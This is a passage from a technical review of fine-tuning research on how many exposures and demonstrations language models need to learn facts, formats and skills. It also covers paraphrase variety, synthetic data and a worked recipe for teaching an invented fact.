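The learning rate, which started at 0.00001 and fell along a cosine curve, may explain part of the slow progress. Many people train LoRA at ten or more times that rate, so each exposure probably moved the weights less than usual, and a higher rate might well reduce both averages. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tried no other learning rates or batch sizes, and they cite earlier work in which training for up to 100 epochs taught nearly every term. The difference between half-known and unknown codes is more likely to carry over to other runs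 than the counts are.

Latent knowledge was also the best predictor of learning speed when Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi accounted for how common each term was. At a given point in training, the model was on average about 2.6 times as likely to learn a code next if it had latent knowledge of it. The model also learned codes faster if they appeared more often in medical papers, but how often the term itself appeared did not help. This makes sense because a model can read the word "ataxia" thousands of times without seeing its code.

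In a second experiment, they trained the model on half of 800 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for biology, and tested it on all of them. Of the 379 untrained terms that the model got wrong at the start, it got 22 right at some point during training, and these were concentrated among the 40 terms of which it had latent knowledge. So training on some codes can help the model recall others that it half knows. This effect, rather than repeated exposure to each code, may explain some of the fast learning in the first experiment.

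In the second experiment, the model also got some codes wrong that it had known at the start, missing 24 of the 43 at least once during training. It was much less likely to miss codes that were in the training set, but latent knowledge of a code had no such effect.

The two studies used about the same number of gradient steps, roughly 2,400 and 2,500, but PaLM 2-S learned every fact in its training set in 50 exposures, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still missing more than a quarter of its codes after 100. Gekhman and colleagues updated all the weights, while Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used LoRA. The answers also differed, since "journalist" is a common word that fits the question, whereas a seven-digit code is close to arbitrary and every digit has to be right.

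### Evidence from pretraining

Pretraining studies can control exposures more strictly because the models start from random weights, with no stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, took this approach to measure how many facts a model can store. They trained models similar in design to GPT-2 on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. They then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

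Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. One person's details take about 48 bits, including 16 for the birth date and 7 to 8 each for most of the others. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of about 4 million people after 1,000 exposures and about 2 million after 100, not counting the storage for their names.

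Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models very large numbers of facts to find the limit of what a model can hold, so their 1,000 exposures are not a general rule for teaching a fact. A typical fine-tuning set is far below that limit. Eight hundred seven-digit codes contain at most 18,600 bits, while rank-64 LoRA on all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B trains about 168 million weights. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be why Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model failed to learn some of the codes.

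Other text in the training data can make an exposure much less effective. Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text to the training data for every token of biography. With 100 exposures, the models stored 20 times less about the people than without the useless text. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than models given 100 exposures and no useless text. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, which suggests that the models could learn which text was worth storing.

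Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured recall of facts about invented people, split into nine groups whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times in the training data. When they mixed the biographies with ordinary web text, a model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. When they trained a model of the same design on biographies alone, it needed far fewer exposures. At one of the learning rates they tried, recall after eight exposures was 58% to 84%, depending on the run.

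In the models trained on biographies alone, recall varied considerably with the learning rate. For facts seen one to eight times, average recall was 50% at a peak rate of 0.001, but lower at both half that rate (37%) and double (34%). An exposure count therefore applies only to the learning rate at which it was measured.

Lu and Zhang mainly studied training with 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less computing power than standard 16-bit arithmetic but is less precise. To reach the same recall as 16-bit training, it needed 1.3 times as many exposures when the training data was only biographies, and 1.5 times as many when they added web text. Yet its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher in the first case and 2% higher in the second. In the biographies-only test data, half the tokens that stated facts were about people who had appeared 256 times in training, and both versions had already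 learned those facts. Average loss can therefore be nearly the same even when one model recalls rare facts less well. The models were tiny, though, and Lu and Zhang tested recall with a sentence pattern from the training data, so their curves don't show whether a model could answer a reworded question.

In the 360-million-parameter models that Gaber and colleagues trained, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

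Zucchet and colleagues studied why recall takes so long to appear. In their usual setup, a 44-million-parameter model saw about 32 biographies of each of 64,000 people, with varied wording and the sentences in random order. The model first went through the plateau, during which it had learned nothing about individuals. The researchers traced this to attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. To complete a sentence about someone's employer, the model has to attend to the person's name. Until it does, the error signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and barely changes what the model stores about that name.

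The researchers tested this explanation by training new models from scratch with attention patterns copied from a partly trained model. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed the delay. This is good evidence that much of the early training builds a general way of looking up facts, which the model then uses for all of them.

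The model also left the plateau sooner when some people appeared more often than others, apparently because it could learn the lookup from the frequent ones. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the frequent people had appeared about 89 times each, and the model gave their details correctly and confidently. The others had appeared about 11 times each, and the model got about half of their details right.

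### Why counts from pretraining and fine-tuning differ

These studies put the exposures needed for good recall anywhere from about ten to a thousand. Part of this range comes from whether the model was already pretrained. A model that starts from random weights has to learn the language and how to retrieve facts, as well as the facts themselves, while a pretrained model already has the first two. Zucchet and colleagues approximated a pretrained model by training first on a small subset of 128,000 people and then on everyone. The model reached 95% accuracy after seeing only 16 biographies per person on average, and fewer for those outside the subset.

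A pretrained model also has a disadvantage, because it may already give a confident wrong answer. As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' model had learned about the people in its training data, it began to invent details for people it had never seen. Fine-tuning had to undo these answers before it could add the right ones. When they fine-tuned on new people, the model lost much of its old knowledge within about a hundred steps and learned the new facts more slowly. Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen about 11 times raised its accuracy on them from 50% to nearly 70%, without the same rapid loss of old knowledge. This fits the difference between half-known and unknown facts in larger models.

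The spacing of exposures matters too, since part of each gain fades while the model trains on other text. In Lu and Zhang's run with web text, a fact with eight exposures appeared about once every 3,800 steps, compared with about once every 250 in the run on biographies alone. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's training, each code appeared about once every 25 steps, so the model had little time to forget it between exposures. An exposure count from such a run therefore gives little indication of how long the model will remember a fact once it trains on other text.

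Each exposure also makes up a different share of the update in the two studies. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's batches held 32 questions, so each question supplied about a thirty-second of the gradient. Lu and Zhang's batches held 32,768 tokens, only a few of which stated any particular fact. Lu and Zhang's usual peak learning rate was 100 times higher, which would by itself make each exposure change the model more, but the models differ so much in size that the two rates aren't directly comparable.

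Researchers who study real pretraining text often can't count exposures to a fact directly, so they may estimate them by counting how often a person or place appears. Gaber and colleagues point out that this can make learning look slower than it is, because many passages mention a person without stating the fact in question.

For these reasons, an exposure count from pretraining can't serve as a target for fine-tuning. A small trial on the actual model, with facts of each grade and the planned learning rate, is a much better guide.

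### Learning from a single pass

In the blog post *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) seemed to show that one exposure could be enough. They fine-tuned an unnamed language model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped suddenly at the start of the second and third epochs, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to under 0.2, but hardly changed during either. If this is the loss on the choice of answer, as their description suggests, the typical probability of the right option rose from 45% to 61% and then to over 82%.

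They first suspected a bug, but other people had seen the same steps with different code, both with and without LoRA. So they ran a test that raised and lowered the learning rate within each of two epochs and kept the questions in the same order. In the second epoch, the loss plunged on questions the model had first seen at a high learning rate, then rose on those it had first seen at a low rate. The model must have retained something about individual questions after seeing them once, and retained more when the learning rate was high, because a general improvement at answering science questions would not produce this pattern.

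This is convincing evidence that one exposure can leave a measurable trace, but it doesn't show that one exposure can teach a new fact. The prompt contained the question and all its possible answers, so the model only had to recognise the right option, and it already did much better than chance on unseen questions. The drop from 0.8 to 0.5 equals about 0.4 bits per question, whereas producing a seven-digit code with no prior knowledge of it requires up to 23 bits.

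Howard and Whitaker measured the drop only on the exact text the model had trained on. They didn't reword the questions, ask for the answers without the options, or check whether the model still remembered the answers after training on something else. On new questions, the model's loss got worse in the last epoch while its accuracy kept improving, which they attributed to overconfidence. A sudden drop in training loss is therefore a sign that the model has begun to memorise its examples. Testing whether it has learned the facts requires asking for them without showing the answers.

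## Wording the training examples: repetition against variety

A model trained many times on one sentence learns to predict that sentence, but users rarely ask about a fact in the same words. The model can use any earlier tokens as cues for the next one, so if the wording never changes, it may come to rely on cues that are missing from users' questions.

### What a model learns from one fixed wording

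Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023, before their work on storage capacity, with the same kind of models and invented biographies. They trained the models on biographies of 100,000 people, each with six sentences that gave one detail apiece. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters recited the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. A model with 682 million parameters still failed, even after 1,350 exposures to each biography. With five biographies per person, differing in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

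After training on single biographies, the model did best on birth dates, at 33%. These always came straight after the name. To find what cued the other details, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. Just after the name, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time, and it became reliable only at the word before the employer. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the details that came first, such as the birth date and university, which a question giving only the name doesn't supply. With five varied biographies, the classifiers could read nearly all the details just after the name.

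Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Training on the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70% accuracy, compared with 41% for five wordings in a fixed order. Mixing questions into pretraining also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. In a companion paper, they note that varied wording matters less when pretraining includes questions.

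### One statement against 24 examples

Those models started from random weights. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar problem in pretrained models when they taught Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B a set of 247 invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge. Repeated training used one statement of the fact in two fixed formats. Varied training used 24 examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in some situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule. In the basic comparison, both methods took 24 gradient steps with one example per step, so the number of exposures was the same.

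The test questions were new. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to apply it, explain how it differs from the ordinary rule, or combine it with ordinary knowledge, as in the question about a Zorvathine vessel holding liquid nitrogen.

The gap between lenient and strict scores was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated training, but 3 to 4 with varied training. The result was similar for both model sizes with LoRA, and for the 4-billion-parameter model when training updated all its weights. Varied training also gave higher strict scores on the questions that required using the fact, so the gap did not shrink simply because the models failed under both gradings.

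Training longer on the repeated examples didn't reliably help, so too little training doesn't explain the difference. The varied examples might instead have helped by including some of the conclusions in the test. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 192 steps on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on showing the model worked applications.

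The task in each example matters too. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) taught five models the same 126 facts about events of 2024 using four different tasks. After training on questions and answers, the models answered 45% to 61% of reworded questions correctly. After training to translate the facts from French into English, they answered 12% to 22% correctly. Models trained to fill in blanks or convert sentences into structured data mostly scored between these two ranges.

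Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much understanding each task requires. A simpler explanation is that the prompt of a translation example already contains the fact, so the model can produce the answer without storing it. A question leaves the fact out, so the model has to learn it to lower its loss. Even the models trained on questions scored 21% to 30% when they had to apply a fact in a wider context. Each fact had only one training question, so these results don't show what a varied set would have achieved.

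### Keeping earlier facts while learning new ones

O'Neill and colleagues also taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts one after another, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. They then tested the model on the first nineteen facts under strict grading, leaving out the questions about how a fact differs from the ordinary rule.

| Training for every fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
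|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, forward KL | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's answers, reverse KL | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

A second set of invented facts gave 2.9% with repeated statements and 36.8% with varied examples.

In the distillation runs, the teacher was the current model with the new fact in its prompt. The student started as the same model, received the same question without the fact, and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. In one version, the teacher wrote the answers beforehand and the student trained on that text. In the other two, the student wrote an answer at each step and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every token. Forward KL weights the mismatch by the teacher's probabilities, so it mainly penalises the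 student for giving low probability to tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probabilities, so it mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

All three distillation runs used the prompts from the varied examples. Training on the student's own answers preserved more than training on the teacher's, but neither matched ordinary fine-tuning on the complete examples. In a wider comparison of 15 combinations of data, method and type of update, those with a larger gap between lenient and strict scores after the first fact tended to have poorer retention after twenty (a rank correlation of −0.68).

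Training on varied examples might make a new fact more durable, or it might do less damage to facts the model has already learned. The 1% and 46% figures can't separate these effects, so O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, changing the wording of the first fact and the later ones independently. They repeated this for 24 different first facts and three random seeds.

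| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first fact by 37.6 percentage points on average. The wording of the first fact had no clear effect. So a model can forget even a carefully taught fact if the next ten facts are taught as repeated sentences.

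The wrong answers suggest why varied training worked better. After the twenty repeated-statement updates, O'Neill and colleagues looked at the facts for which the model got every question wrong. In 225 of 327 wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. Training repeatedly on one sentence seems to make the model produce that sentence in reply to many unrelated questions. But repeated training also changed the weights more than varied training did over the same 24 steps. The study didn't control for this, so smaller weight changes may explain part of the advantage of variety.

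Varying the wording of the training examples didn't prevent the model from getting worse at other tasks. After twenty updates with varied wording, its score on 100 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A penalty that kept successive LoRA updates from overlapping didn't clearly improve retention either.

### Spreading exposures over different questions

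In a much larger experiment, repeating the same queries more often made a model more accurate on those queries but less accurate on new ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, trained Qwen3 models to answer a search query with a short code for the web page the user wants. On 32 million pages with two queries each, raising the exposures per query from 2 to 16 increased the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those queries from 20.5% to 67.4%. Its accuracy on new queries for pages in the same set fell from 17.9% to 14.5%, barely above the 13.7% it had scored before training on these pages.

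Repetition could therefore make up for a model's small size only on queries the model had already seen. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained on each query just twice, scored 64.3% on the trained queries and 22.1% on new ones.

Xu and colleagues then took the 3.8 million pages that had at least 16 queries and compared two ways of giving each page 16 training samples. Repeating two queries eight times each gave 18.6% accuracy on new queries, while using 16 different queries once each gave 30.6%. Each page had the same number of exposures in both runs, so extra training can't explain the difference. Most of the gain came on new queries that resembled one of the 16, but accuracy also rose from 6.8% to 14.0% on those that resembled none of them. The queries were real searches for relatively popular pages, and Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once. The model also had to produce a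 page code rather than explain or apply a fact.

*Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar, earlier comparison using GPT-4 fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers generated questions about six sports events, five of which took place after the model's training data ended. Training on ten questions per fact for three epochs beat training on five questions per fact for six epochs on all six events, although both gave each fact 30 exposures. For some events the difference was only 3 to 5 percentage points. The cricket comparison is less informative because the five-question run overfitted badly.

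### From single facts to whole documents

When training examples are written from a document, variety helps only if they cover all of its facts. Mecklenburg and colleagues first had GPT-4 write questions about each section of an article until the questions were ten times as long as the text. About 20% of the facts still had no question, while one had more than 25. They then had GPT-4 list the facts and write the same number of questions for each. Accuracy rose more steadily as they added questions this way, though this method also produced about twice as much text at each level. Using a search program to supply the relevant text still worked better than either kind of fine-tuning.

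In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. They tested it on multiple-choice questions without giving it the texts. After training on the originals, the model did worse on the questions than it had before. Training on paraphrases helped a little, but the gains from adding more paraphrases soon became small.

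Their method, EntiGraph, has a model list the people, places and ideas in a document and then write about how pairs and triples of them are related. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way. Training on them raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, and the gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. The full gain was 80% of the improvement from letting the original model search the documents. Combining training with search gave 62.6%.

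Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which training only memorises relations that the text states. One document may link A to B and B to C but never mention A and C together. A generated text that discusses A and C puts the missing link into the training data. After t such texts, the share of relations that the model knows is approximately

p + C × (1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share that the documents state directly, and C is the further share that follows by combining statements. The sum divides those further relations into groups. μₖ is the size of group k as a fraction of the whole, and aₖ is the chance that one new text supplies a given relation in it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, about 63% of the group will have appeared after 1,000 texts. Common relations appear early and rare ones much later, so the curve keeps rising for a long time but gradually slows.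 It fits the measured accuracy well, and it implies a ceiling, because rewriting can't add a relation that doesn't follow from the documents.

This may also explain why plain restatements worked so well for O'Neill and colleagues but not for Yang and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues taught isolated facts, which have few links to other facts that a restatement could miss, and their restatements included many different questions. Yang and colleagues used books, and questions about a book often depend on several passages at once.

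In later work, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models propose their own strategies for studying the material, then trained them on text generated with those strategies (*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*). Their 8-billion-parameter model answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, about four times the score from ordinary fine-tuning. On questions about company finances, which draw on harder documents, the method reached only 26%. They also trained a model of the same size on 1 trillion generated tokens, and it beat models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions.

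### Who pays for the variety

One can object that none of this makes learning more efficient, because the effort moves from collecting examples to running the model that writes them. The objection is strong for Yang and colleagues' library, because their method needs few source documents but far more computation than reading them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 350 tokens for every token in the originals and had to read a document each time it wrote about one. Llama 3 8B then trained on the result twice, for about 910 million tokens in total.

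Varying the wording of a single fact takes little computation. Twenty-four examples of 50 tokens each come to 1,200 tokens, and in O'Neill and colleagues' basic comparison, the varied examples required no more gradient steps than the repeated statement. Some kinds of variety don't require a language model to write the examples, since a short program can shuffle sentences, as Allen-Zhu and Li did.

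The method may also depend on a stronger model passing on its own knowledge or ability through the texts it writes. Yang's thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), tests this by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained, to write the EntiGraph texts. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo's texts, but it rose at the same rate with more text and was still rising at 334 million tokens. By then it exceeded the 51.3% that GPT-4-Turbo scored without the documents. A stronger writing model is therefore useful but not essential, at least for fairly simple stories and articles.

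Claude Sonnet 5 wrote O'Neill and colleagues' training examples and, in separate calls, the test questions. In the distillation runs, Qwen3-4B supplied the answers. Retention was lower in those runs, but the training method also differed, so Qwen3-4B's answers may not be the cause. The results don't show how well a small model would do if it wrote all its own examples.

Models that write training examples also make mistakes, which the trained model may then learn. *Continually self-improving AI* reports a check of 150 sentences from GPT-4-Turbo's texts. About half were interpretations, and the source supported 94% of the rest. The error rate would probably be higher for material such as research papers. A person can check every line of a 24-example file, but nobody can check 455 million tokens that way.

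### A recipe for one invented fact

The first step in teaching a model that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C is to write at least ten test questions that require the fact, including some that combine it with other knowledge. These questions should stay out of the training file. The question about a Zorvathine vessel holding liquid nitrogen is a good one to hold back.

The next step is to write 24 training examples. The split below adds reversed questions to the kinds of examples O'Neill and colleagues used, because models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned in one direction. The numbers are a starting point and haven't been optimized through testing.

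| Kind | Number | Example prompt | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 6 | Describe how Zorvathine reacts to cold. | Below −10 °C, this metal turns from solid to liquid. |
| Direct question | 6 | When does Zorvathine melt? | When its temperature drops below −10 °C. |
| Reversed question | 4 | Which metal becomes liquid when cooled below −10 °C? | Zorvathine. |
| Consequence | 4 | Someone leaves a Zorvathine spoon in a freezer at −18 °C. What happens to it? | It melts, because −18 °C is below −10 °C. |
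| Contrast | 4 | How do iron and Zorvathine differ when both cool from 20 °C to −20 °C? | The iron stays solid, while the Zorvathine melts. |

The examples should vary the order of the details as well as the words, so that the temperature sometimes comes before the name. Most prompts should leave out the detail that the answer has to supply. If a model writes the examples, it needs the fact in its instructions each time, and someone needs to check every answer, because the model may revert to ordinary physics and write that the metal melts when heated.

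For Qwen3-4B, O'Neill and colleagues used rank-16 LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of one example. At that batch size, one epoch of this file would take 24 gradient steps and expose the model to the fact 24 times. Other models may need different settings.

It helps to grade the test strictly. If the model can give the melting point but answers that the vessel would stay solid, it makes sense to add more consequences with different objects and temperatures before adding epochs. It also helps to ask the model whether iron melts in a freezer. If it now answers yes, it is applying the new rule too widely. A few correct examples about ordinary metals may fix that, although O'Neill and colleagues didn't test this remedy.

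## Teaching a skill or format from demonstrations

Developers usually teach skills and formats with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with worked answers. Estimates of how many a model needs range from a few dozen to more than ten thousand. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the model could do before training and in how researchers scored it.

### Small sets that worked

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a pretrained model into a passable assistant with 1,000 demonstrations, at a time when some developers were using millions. They took 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or edited another 250. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs in batches of 32, or about 470 gradient steps. They then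 chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by judging each one's answers to 50 held-out prompts.

Crowd workers compared Zhou and colleagues' model, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and they tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But they didn't compare their model with LLaMA without any fine-tuning, so the result doesn't measure how much the 1,000 examples added.

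When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed flat. Filtering out poor answers raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding a few examples of a missing format helped far more. The 65-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 demonstrations, all single exchanges, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns in longer conversations. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46, although each test covered only ten conversations.

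Two studies from early 2025 applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions and solve most problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems. The February 2025 version of *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on 817 worked solutions brought the model to 94.8% on MATH and 57.1% on AIME, a much harder American competition. The paper compares these scores with 59.2% and 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about 100 times as many examples. The lower scores are not those of Qwen before this training, so the difference doesn't show what the 817 examples added.

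In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, with solutions written by Google's Gemini. It scored 50% on AIME 2024. The score rose to 57% when a program added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it check its work. The increase amounts to about two of the exam's 30 problems and required no further training. A later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's solutions with ones from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *Continually self-improving AI* interprets the s1 result as a sign that the ability was already latent in the pretrained weights, which would explain why so few examples were enough.

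The small example counts don't include the work of choosing the examples or their repetition during training. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger reasoning models solved too often. Kopiczko and colleagues note that LIMO trained for 15 epochs and s1 for 5, so LIMO trained on about 12,000 solutions and s1 on about 5,000, counting repeats.

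### Skills that keep improving with more examples

The flat curve in *LIMA* may reflect what the researchers measured. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, scored models on whether their answers were right, and found that accuracy kept rising with more demonstrations. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, updating all the weights for three epochs on sets that ranged from 100 examples to several thousand. The results roughly followed a power law:

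P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of distinct examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Using ten times as many examples multiplies the accuracy by 10^(1/b), so a larger b means slower improvement. For Llama-3-8B on grade-school maths problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve therefore gives about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The last column of the table is calculated from b.

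| Task for Llama-3-8B | Examples available | b | Relative gain from ten times the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 7,500 | 7.66 | 35% |
| Questions that need two facts | 2,700 | 7.77 | 34% |
| Following instructions, closely matched data | 5,000 | 11.90 | 21% |
| Following instructions, general data | 15,000 | 21.12 | 12% |
| Writing code | 10,000 | 23.43 | 10% |

The curve fits the results only roughly. With 1,000 examples, measured accuracy was 46.5% on maths, close to the curve, but 36% on the two-fact questions, where the curve gives 28%. The two-fact test had only 100 questions. The number of gradient steps also rose with the number of examples, from 150 steps for 100 maths examples to about 1,400 for 7,500, so the curve reflects both additional examples and longer training. The power law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

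To see what improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B had learned most of the required layout after 100 examples and improved little on it after that, but they kept making fewer reasoning and arithmetic errors up to the largest training sets. A hundred demonstrations may be enough to teach a format, even when skill at the task is still improving after thousands.

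They also trained Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 examples from *LIMA* and compared it with the version trained on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the maths test, and the maths version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it chose the LIMA version's 84% of the time and the maths version's less than 1%. This kind of comparison can evidently reward a conversational style and miss a threefold difference in correctness. The helpfulness scores in *LIMA* may have levelled off for the same reason, because they also came from a model's overall rating of each answer.

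Summarizing more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra writes that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reason in steps. More examples still help, but the added gains are small relative to what the examples cost.

A newer curve comes from Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to work from long documents in its prompt. The model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They made the examples from public documents, changing the names and numbers so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and had a larger model write answers with its reasoning. They tested the trained model on CL-bench, a set of tasks on unfamiliar material by Dou and colleagues. The step counts below reflect three epochs per run in batches of 32.

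| Distinct examples | Gradient steps (approximate) | CL-bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% |
| 100 | 9 | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 20.2% |
| 9,625 | 902 | 22.8% |

The curve keeps rising, but more slowly. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples added 4.2 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 9,625 added 2.6. Nine gradient steps is very little training, so part of the early rise may come from extra steps rather than extra examples. Training on the same 100 examples for more epochs would have tested this.

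The choice of examples mattered about as much as their number. Wu and colleagues had three teacher models answer the same questions, and the trained model scored between 19.7% and 22.8% depending on which teacher's answers it learned from. It scored lowest when it learned from the strongest teacher. In another comparison, with 3,000 examples, the score fell from 19.2% to 17.8% when they stopped filtering out questions that the teacher could answer without the document.

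Training on worked cases can therefore help a model that fails to apply the information in its prompt, although more than three-quarters of the tasks remained unsolved. The gain was largest on fictional material, where accuracy rose from 17.5% to 31.1%. On material from public documents, it rose only from 9.0% to 12.2%. The training documents were all altered versions of public ones, so the model probably learned a general way of working from a text and not just the contents of those documents.

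### Repeating examples or adding new ones

Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite advice. Kopiczko and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of updates, training on fewer reasoning examples and repeating them more often works better. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge recommend adding fresh examples and keeping to about two epochs.

Both teams compared training runs that processed the same total number of examples, counting repeats. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of gradient steps, with one example in each, so 51,200 steps could mean 51,200 examples seen once or 400 seen 128 times. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge compared, for instance, 5,000 examples seen twice with 10,000 seen once. The disagreement comes from other differences between the studies.

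| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, before any instruction training | Mainly Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Demonstrations | Long reasoning on maths, code and general requests | Work for four business customers, such as support and document editing |
| Distinct examples | 200 to 51,200 | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| Epochs | 1 to 256 | 1 to 8 |
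| Main measure | Correct final answers | Loss on held-out examples |

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Heavy repetition worsened held-out loss in both studies, and they don't clearly disagree about the quality of the models' work. With 5,000 examples, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge found the lowest loss at about two epochs, but an AI judge's scores for the models' work held steady or rose through eight. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that LLaMA's answers improved while its predictions of held-out text got worse.

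The main evidence that fresh examples work better than repeated ones is lower loss. When O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge replaced repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones, the loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. It fell again in every comparison when they increased the number to 15,000. But they scored each of these models on only 50 task examples, which is too few to show whether the models got better at the task.

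The models also differed in what they still had to learn. Kopiczko and colleagues started with base models that had to learn to finish long reasoning. Their results for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, distinguish finishing from answering correctly. All three runs took 51,200 steps.

| Training set | Answers finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
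| 51,200 examples, 1 epoch | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 12,800 examples, 4 epochs | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| 3,200 examples, 16 epochs | 99% | 41% | 40% |

Overall accuracy tripled, while accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, going from 43% in the first row to 41% in the last. On this test, repetition seems mainly to have taught the model to finish its answers. It may have taught more than that, because a model that finishes only a third of its answers probably finishes those to the easier questions. The 41% would then cover harder questions than the 43%.

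Another experiment suggests that the model learned the form of a solution more than its content. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and separately on 400 that ended in a right one. It scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after training on the wrong solutions and 37.3% after training on the right ones. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have made them more useful to learn from.

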